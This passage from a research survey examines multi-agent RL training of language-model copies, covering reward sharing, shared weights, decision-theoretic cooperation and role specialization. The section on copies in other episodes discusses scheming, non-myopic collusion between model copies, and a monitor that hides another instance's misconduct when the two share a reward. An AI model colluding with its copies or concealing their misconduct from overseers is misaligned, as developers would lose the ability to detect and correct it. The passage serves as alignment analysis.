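|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORY, pioneer | Yes, in full | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CORY, observer | Yes, in full | No | No | No | No |
| Multiagent finetuning | Only through the vote | Yes | No | No | No |
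| MADA-RL, generator | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| MAPoRL, influence-aware reward | Yes, in part | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MAPoRL, cumulative reward | No | Yes | No | Only if the help comes back to it | No |
| MAGRPO | Yes, one team score | Yes | No | It has no separate score | No |
| AT-GRPO | Yes, plus its own score | Yes, but later effects earn nothing | Sometimes | No | No |
| Dr. MAS | Yes, one team score | Yes | Sometimes | It has no separate score | No |
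| CoSIR | Yes, what teammates learn | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost of 0.01 per statement | No |
| Kimi K2.5, orchestrator | Yes | Yes | No | It has no separate score | No |
| Avalon-M1 | Yes, one total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The reward gives a copy an incentive to help its partner only if the copy can affect the partner's score and is rewarded for improving it. CORY's observer receives the pioneer's score but acts too late to change it. In MADA-RL, a generator's answer can help the critics, but the generator gets no reward for that help.

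In Avalon-M1, the environment attaches rewards to individual tool calls, so one agent may earn more than another, and an agent can lose some of its own reward by helping. Zarov and colleagues train every agent on the team's total reward. An agent that stops its own work to fix another agent's bug therefore gets a higher training reward if the other agent gains more than the helper loses.

The rewards also encourage larger teams. Each task limits the number of specialists, and the team loses points in proportion to the places it leaves empty. A deadline encourages larger teams less directly, because only the reward earned before it counts and agents working in parallel can earn more in that time. Neither the penalty nor the deadline directly rewards useful messages.

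Every row of the table has the same answer in the last column. Training could reward favouritism towards copies only if a model was trained with both copies and other partners, could tell them apart, and got more reward for helping the copies. Most of these runs use only copies, and MAPoRL's mixed pairs contain no copies.

### Shared weights without a shared reward

Agents can share a reward or weights without sharing both. In MAGRPO, they share a reward but not weights. Amato treats parameter sharing as an optional technique in cooperative learning. The distinction matters because it can determine whether training encourages agents to help each other or eliminates that help. The following illustrative calculation does not come from any of the papers.

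Two copies of a model each decide whether to help the other, without seeing the other's choice. A copy that helps loses 1 point, and its partner gains 3. If each copy helps with probability p, it loses p points and gains 3p on average. Its expected payoff is therefore 2p, which is highest when both always help.

Suppose each copy trains on its own payoff. Let a be 1 if a copy helps and 0 if it doesn't, so that copy 1 earns r₁ = 3a₂ − a₁. The usual update compares what copy 1 earns when it helps with what it earns when it doesn't:

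$$\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid a_1=1]-\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid a_1=0]=(3p-1)-3p=-1.$$

The partner is equally likely to help in both cases, so its contribution cancels and the slope is −1 at every value of p. Training therefore lowers p until neither copy helps and both earn nothing, even though each copy's expected payoff rises with p.

The update goes the wrong way because it leaves out part of the derivative. When the copies share weights, a change in p changes both actions:

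$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_1]}{dp}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_1\,\nabla_p\log\pi(a_1)\big]}_{-1}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_1\,\nabla_p\log\pi(a_2)\big]}_{+3}=2.$$

Standard training multiplies each copy's reward by the gradient of that copy's own action, which keeps only the first term. Giving both copies the summed reward, r₁ + r₂, fixes this. Copy 1's help lowers r₁ by 1 point and raises r₂ by 3, so the slope is +2. The two copies' updates add up to +4, which is the slope of the team's expected payoff, 4p. With separate weights, the slope for each copy's own probability would still be −1 under individual rewards and +2 under the summed reward, so the reward determines the direction of the update whether or not the copies share weights.

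The example assumes one simultaneous choice, no KL penalty, and independently sampled actions. If helping could lead the partner to help in return later in the same episode, individual rewards might be enough. They would also be enough if the correlation ρ between the copies' actions exceeded 1/3, because the slope for individual rewards is 3ρ − 1. The correlation is 1 for deterministic copies with the same input, but 0 for copies that sample separately from the same probabilities, however similar their weights.

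*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment of this kind with a real language model, Kimi K2.6. The researchers trained an adapter for it on 32 prompts, each a version of a game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. In one prompt, two market vendors chose whether to hold or slash their prices, and the model was told that the other vendor was an instance of the same model reading the same sheet.

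Kimi wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each response's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages −0.07 points and each defector 1.07. The update therefore favours defection, even though every response would earn 1 point if all 16 cooperated. Over 70 training steps, the model learned to defect and its average reward fell. A commenter on the article points out that grading by a team's total reward would reinforce mutual cooperation.

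### What a model might learn from helping

A reward that favours helping a partner can teach the model different things. It may learn to help any partner, for example by explaining its reasoning clearly. It may learn private conventions, such as a signal that only its training partners interpret correctly. Or it may learn to reason from the fact that its partner is a copy.

The essay *Can you control the past* describes a case where the only reason to cooperate is that the other party is a copy. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. It and a perfect copy are in identical surroundings, and each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Neither can influence the other, but identical deterministic systems with identical inputs make the same choice, so either both receive a million or both receive a thousand. An AI that accepts this reasoning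 sends the money.

All three lessons can produce the same behaviour between copies that trained together. They predict different results when the partner changes:

| Change after training | Helping any partner | Private conventions | Reasoning about copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable partner from another model family | Little change | Much worse | Less help, if the agent knows |
| A copy from a separate training run | Little change | Much worse | Little change, if the agent knows |
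| The same partner, which the prompt calls a different model | No change | No change | Less help |

The training experiments provide only part of this evidence. The models in MAPoRL's mixed pairs can't have relied on reasoning about copies, but Park and colleagues trained the two models in each pair together, so they may have relied on private conventions.

ACC-Collab comes closer to a test with a new partner, because it also paired its trained actor with an untrained critic. The actor kept most of the trained pair's gain, so that part of the gain didn't depend on a convention between the trained agents. Some of it may not have depended on cooperation either, since the actor could have become better at answering on its own.

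In Avalon-M1, a measure of how often agents offered help rose from about 10% early in training towards 60% near the end. In a task about betting on American football, a specialist saw that the shared workspace had no model yet, so it asked the teammate building one how the work was going and offered to help. That looks like ordinary helpfulness, and a different language model could understand the message. But every agent ran on the same weights and had trained under the same reward, so the increase alone can't rule out the other two explanations.

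### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers outside language-model training have studied private conventions for years. In self-play, an agent learns a game by practising with copies of itself. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores agents get with partners from the same training run and with partners from separate runs of the same method. The table averages the results over six kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked V2. Other-Play is a training method that uses a game's symmetries to discourage arbitrary conventions.

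| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The self-play agents worked well with their training partners but scored lower with agents trained the same way from a different random seed, which didn't share their private conventions.

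The language models in the last two rows wrote programs to play the game. They tested each program only with copies of itself and then revised it, while the models' weights stayed fixed. They were instructed to prepare for partners they had never met. Practising with copies therefore need not produce private conventions, at least when a capable designer is trying to avoid them. A team reward doesn't include an instruction to prepare for unfamiliar partners. Agents that write to each other in English may still develop fewer private signals than agents that learn a game from scratch, and a KL penalty discourages unusual signals.

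*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning about copies more directly. In one of its games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can remove a wall to show Bob the animal, which deducts 5 points from the team's score, or she can signal with a light, which deducts nothing. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall therefore guarantees a net 5 points. If Bob always guesses, signalling does better on average only if he interprets the light correctly more than 75% of the time.

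Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues then added a statement to the prompt that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, which had removed the wall more than 95% of the time, dropped to about 50% when they saw a dog. The models behaved as though a copy would share their convention, although they didn't follow one consistently.

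Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, which let it coordinate with itself but not with models that chose the opposite meaning. Knowing that its partner is a copy can therefore help a model, provided it can predict its own behaviour. Newer models have not improved uniformly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 removed it more often when it reasoned more.

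These tests used existing models and involved no team training between copies. The missing experiment would train agents with a team reward, then separately vary the partner's actual identity and the identity given in the prompt.

### Copies in other episodes

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, ask about copies because of a risk called scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term for an AI that has goals beyond the current episode and performs well in training in order to gain power later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, describes how even a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode might give up reward for the benefit of a later one. In its example, pressing a button earns the model 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. A model that expects its earlier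 copies to reason as it does may conclude that if it presses, the previous copy probably pressed too, leaving it with −9 points, whereas if it refrains, the previous copy probably refrained too, leaving it with 0. It would then refrain, although giving up the point benefits only a later copy. *Non-myopia stories* likewise suggests that a model with short-term goals might cooperate with its copies because their decisions are correlated.

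Team training makes the episode larger. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can include many transcripts. By that definition, everything Avalon-M1's nine agents do during five hours of work is one episode. Helping another agent within that episode is a normal way to earn reward, but no reward in these methods depends on helping a copy in another task.

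There is still reason to think cooperation could spread further. A model whose goal is to raise the team's score and one whose goal is for its copies to succeed may behave identically in training. If so, they would receive the same updates, and the reward would not favour either goal.

The Kimi experiment shows that training in a narrow game can also change a model's general views. After learning to defect, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of choice. That theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so it treats a copy's choice as fixed. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from a rival theory to the causal one, and only two moved the other way. A commenter on the experiment suggests that rewarding cooperation between copies would have the opposite effect, but the published experiment doesn't test this.

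Some current models already favour cooperation in principle. When asked for the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if its decision also determined what every copy following the same reasoning will do. But a model that endorses the theory may not follow it when doing so would lower its reward.

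Selection between whole models could also favour such cooperation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent plays every round against its past self. The agents were trained to maximise only their immediate reward, which favours defection. Population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst-performing agents with copies of the best, could still produce agents that cooperated with their future selves. An agent that cooperates starts the next round in a better situation, so it does better over the interval between selections. Developers who keep the best of several trained versions of a model also select between policies, though from fewer candidates and less often.

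The first argument against is that ordinary policy-gradient training favours pressing in the button example. The previous copy's choice is already fixed when the model acts, much like the pioneer's score in CORY, and pressing earns 1 point more whatever that choice was. One comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes this argument and predicts that reward-seeking models won't collude if developers train them in sufficiently similar multi-agent settings.

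A team reward also makes reasoning about copies unnecessary. In the helping example, helping adds 2 points to the summed reward whether the partner is a copy, a different model or a simple program. An agent that considers only the effects of its own action will help just as one that reasons about copies will, so training does not particularly favor reasoning about copies.

The results from Avalon-M1 fit this. In a stag hunt, a game in which hunting together earns a higher reward but hunting alone is safe, the share of agents that chose to hunt together fell from 98% to 56% during training. In the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues quote, the agents treat the other players' choices as uncertain and don't assume that copies will choose alike.

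Wider generalization seems less likely with these methods, because cooperation across episodes does not affect the reward and any sacrifice for it lowers the agent's score. But a team reward also removes the pressure to defect that appeared in the Kimi experiment. If a model already tends to cooperate with its copies, training it only in teams with a common reward may leave that tendency in place.

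The choice of who shares a reward matters most when one copy monitors another. Redwood Research argues that a monitor that cares only about its own reward would probably report misconduct by another instance of the same model, since hiding it could lower the monitor's reward and brings no benefit. The argument weakens if the misconduct is too subtle for developers to recognise, because reporting it might then earn nothing. It would fail if developers trained both copies on a shared score, since the monitor would then lose reward whenever its report lowered the other copy's result.

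## What the cases show about specialization and role diversity

Copies that share a reward can still do different jobs. Papers on team training use "specialization" and "diversity" for four different things. A developer can assign roles in the prompts. Training can give the agents different weights. Agents with the same weights can behave differently because they have received different inputs. And several agents can give varied answers to one question, as a single model does when it answers more than once.

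### A test for each meaning

Let π_i(a | x) be the probability that agent i writes a after reading x. Assigning an agent a role changes x. Different weights matter only if they give two agents different probabilities for the same x. Agents that share a policy always have the same probabilities for the same x, so only their inputs can differ. Their answers can vary even when both the inputs and the probabilities are the same, because each answer is a separate sample.

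| Meaning | Test | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | Delete the role descriptions, but keep the agents, tools, order of turns and token budget | The agents behave more alike |
| Different weights | Give every agent the same prompt, and try each agent in every role | Responses differ, and each agent does best in its own role |
| Different behavior from the same weights | Keep the weights and exchange the agents' prompts and histories | The behavior moves with the context |
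| Varied answers | Take an equal number of answers from one model with one prompt | The team's answers vary more than the repeated samples |

Swapping two policies between roles can mislead because it changes both roles at once. Zhao and colleagues swapped the two AT-GRPO policies, and accuracy collapsed. But the original and swapped teams are only two of the four possible combinations, and the other two have one policy playing both roles. Suppose the tool policy scored 90% when it played both roles and the planning policy scored 5%. The collapse would then come entirely from the planning policy's inability to write programs, and the tool policy would be a good generalist.

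### Older work on sharing weights

One network can in principle play any set of roles. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for agents whose input includes a label i for their identity:

$$\pi\big(a\mid (o,i)\big)=\pi_i(a\mid o).$$

The label gives each agent a different input, so the shared policy can treat each one separately. A role prompt serves the same purpose for a language model. The proof shows only that a suitable shared policy exists, and training may not find it, although the paper describes the result as convergence to optimal policies.

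In experiments with five video games, the best way to label the agents varied a lot. In Prospector, where bankers and prospectors have different jobs, the best run marked each type with an all-black or all-white image layer and had an average reward of 40.1. The best run with any other kind of label reached 12.2. In Entombed Cooperative, where the two agents are identical, six of the ten best runs used no label at all.

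*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) reports that a shared network can learn badly even with labels. In one of the paper's tasks, each agent must move to the landmark of its own color but can't see what color it is. The table gives the best average return for each arrangement (higher is better).

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with labels | One network per group |
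|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored landmarks, 30 agents of 5 types | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft battle, 10 units of 3 types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

In the landmark task, the labels gave the shared network all the information it needed, but it still did much worse than separate networks. Making the network larger as the number of colors grew didn't help, so Christianos and colleagues attribute the problem to interference between the agents' updates rather than a lack of capacity. In the warehouse task, rewards are rare and separate networks learned almost nothing, while a shared network could learn from every robot's successes. In the StarCraft task, the only one with a team reward, even a shared network without labels beat separate ones.

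The last column shows Christianos and colleagues' own method, selective parameter sharing. Before the main training, a model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. An algorithm then groups agents with similar predictions, and each group shares a network. They acknowledge that this can't separate agents that have the same observations and rewards but need different roles. Copies of a language model under a team reward come close to that case, except for differences in their prompts and tools. *HyperMARL* (2024) avoids the grouping step by using a second network to generate each agent's weights, and its results on the landmark tasks are competitive with selective sharing.

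These networks were tiny and started from random weights. A language model can already follow different role prompts before team training, so interference may be a smaller problem for it.

Agents can also divide work without assigned roles. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), all the agents in a game of hide-and-seek shared one policy and received a team reward. The hiders learned to build shelters, and each often fetched a different box. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes in place than a single hider. That count is weak evidence by itself, since extra hiders would lock more boxes even without coordinating. Agents with separate policies reached the same stages of play but needed more experience, so in this game sharing weights sped up learning without preventing a division of labor.

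### Shared language models in different roles

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* shows that one adapter can handle two quite different jobs, generating and evaluating. At the last checkpoint examined for the 1.7B model, the evaluator with a shared policy sent back 96% of the wrong first attempts that the length limit had cut off, compared with 90% for the evaluator with a separate policy. So the shared policy's lower accuracy doesn't come from an inability to act as the evaluator.

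Separate weights may still help later in training. Park, Cho and Lee compared shared and separate adapters for their model that searches for evidence and writes answers. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early on, but separate adapters overtook it and the gap kept growing. They attribute this to less interference between the roles. They measured accuracy on the training questions. Each role also had its own reward, so the result may not carry over to a team reward.

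In Avalon-M1, the lead agent writes its specialists' job descriptions. During training, the share of "lead" roles among new hires in software-building tasks rose from about 1% to 11%. Zarov and colleagues found that specialists hired as leads made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists and spent 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. These figures directly measure differences in behavior between agents with the same weights, but they don't separate the effect of an agent's title from that of its later history.

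The teams in *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) consist of copies of one small Qwen3 model with a shared policy, a team reward and no assigned roles. Each agent receives a random name in every episode, so it can't learn habits that depend on its name. In one task, four agents each search their own copy of a branching set of rooms for the exit. They all see the doors in the same order, so agents with the same habits start down the same branch.

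Messages solved this problem by letting agents claim different branches and report the ones they had finished. Teams with messages succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, and the overlap between the rooms their agents explored fell by nearly half. Teams trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often and did especially badly when the exit was behind the third door. This is fairly direct evidence that agents can divide labor through context alone, although Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. The agents also started from demonstrations, and without those the team had no significant advantage over four agents that had trained alone.

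The division of labor didn't depend on the team reward. Agents rewarded only for finding the exit themselves did about as well, because a partner's report also helps the agent that reads it. The team reward mattered in another task, where each agent held one number and the team had to list them all. With individual rewards, many agents stopped sharing their numbers and the team succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 93% under the team reward.

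### Does diversity cause better results?

Diverse teams often do better, but diversity may not be the reason. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents on seven benchmarks. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds. They could differ in persona (such as mathematician or logician), in underlying model (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B), in both or in neither.

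To measure variety, an embedding model turns each of a team's n responses into a vector. Yang and colleagues put the cosine similarities between these vectors into a matrix and divide it by n, so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1. Their measure is

$$K^*=2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j\log_2\lambda_j}.$$

K* is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and n if they are all at right angles to each other. For example, two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a K* of 1.22. The table shows results for voting. ARC is a set of school science questions.

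| Differences between agents | Best accuracy at any team size, all benchmarks (%) | Accuracy on ARC (%) | K* on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 81.3 | 1.201 |
| Personas | 66.0 | 81.5 | 1.349 |
| Models | 71.5 | 83.8 | 1.245 |
| Both | 76.9 | 87.5 | 1.521 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3%. But the figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest. A mixed team can benefit from its strongest member, so the comparison doesn't show that two mixed agents would beat 16 copies of the best model.

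Personas added only half a point in teams made of copies of one model (first two rows), but they added 4 to 9 points to the average voting score in teams that already mixed models.

The ARC results also show that K* doesn't reliably measure useful variety. Personas raised it more than three times as much as mixing models did, yet accuracy barely changed. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated K* separately for correct and wrong answers, and suggest that teams do well when the correct answers are more varied than the wrong ones. On ARC, however, the correct answers were more varied in every kind of team, including the debating teams that became less accurate with personas. This may be partly because most of the answers were correct and K* can reach higher values in a larger group.

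Other tests from 2026 change one factor at a time. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) allowed every team three model calls. Replacing agents that differed only in their prompts with specialists that had their own trained adapters raised the F1 score by 12.1 points with Qwen and 7.9 with Llama. In control experiments, most of the gain came from supervised training on the pooled data, and a smaller part came from differences between the specialists. MADA-RL's comparison is consistent with this, since sharing one trained adapter among all the agents in a role lowered accuracy slightly at most.

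*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) deleted the role descriptions from teams solving competition mathematics problems. With roles, every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. Without roles, that rose to at least 85%, mainly because the planner also started answering. The roles changed what the agents did but didn't improve the first answer. The version without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, which probably explains some of the change in behavior.

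Giving an agent a job title seems to help little by itself. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), giving GPT-4o-mini various professional titles worked no better than giving it no role. A role helped only when it came with a capability that constrained how the agent worked.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Weights | What pushes the agents together or apart | Evidence of how much they differ |
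|---|---|---|---|
| CORY | Separate | Exchanging roles pushes them together | Similar reward curves |
| Multiagent finetuning | Separate | Separate training data keeps them apart | Measures of text that also pick up differences in wording |
| MAPoRL | Separate | Separate updates allow differences, but the reward formula is the same | No direct measure |
| MAGRPO | Separate | Each agent writes a different part | Patterns in the finished programs, but no swap |
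| AT-GRPO | Both tested | Roles have different prompts, tools and individual rewards | A swap of both roles at once |
| Dr. MAS | Both tested | Roles have different prompts | Sample dialogues |
| Avalon-M1 | Shared | Job descriptions and histories differ | Counts of tool calls and messages by role |
| s³ | Shared | Messages lead agents to different branches | Overlap in the search, with and without messages |

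CORY, MAPoRL and Dr. MAS provide the least evidence about specialization because they mostly report scores, and a team's score can rise even if every agent improves in the same way. Where the agents have separate weights, running each trained agent on the same prompts would be an easy first test of whether they behave differently.

Many of the gains, including those of CORY and MAPoRL, could come partly from extra computation. Zarov and colleagues measured this effect for Avalon-M1 by making a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organization. On the 11 benchmarks where the organization had beaten an ordinary single agent, the longer run recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent agents, with the same model choosing among their answers, came within a point of the organization on average over 14 benchmarks. The organization had a clearer advantage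 in speed, taking about a third of the estimated time of the single long run.

A few gains remain after such controls. On JobBench, a test of professional work, Avalon-M1's organization scored 37.0%, against 33.0% for the long single run and 25.2% for the independent agents. In the search for an exit, six communicating agents succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six agents that had each trained and worked alone. Jha and colleagues gave both groups the same number of training attempts and the same token allowance per agent. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At the largest team sizes, independent agents nearly always found the exit too, so a division of labor could add little.
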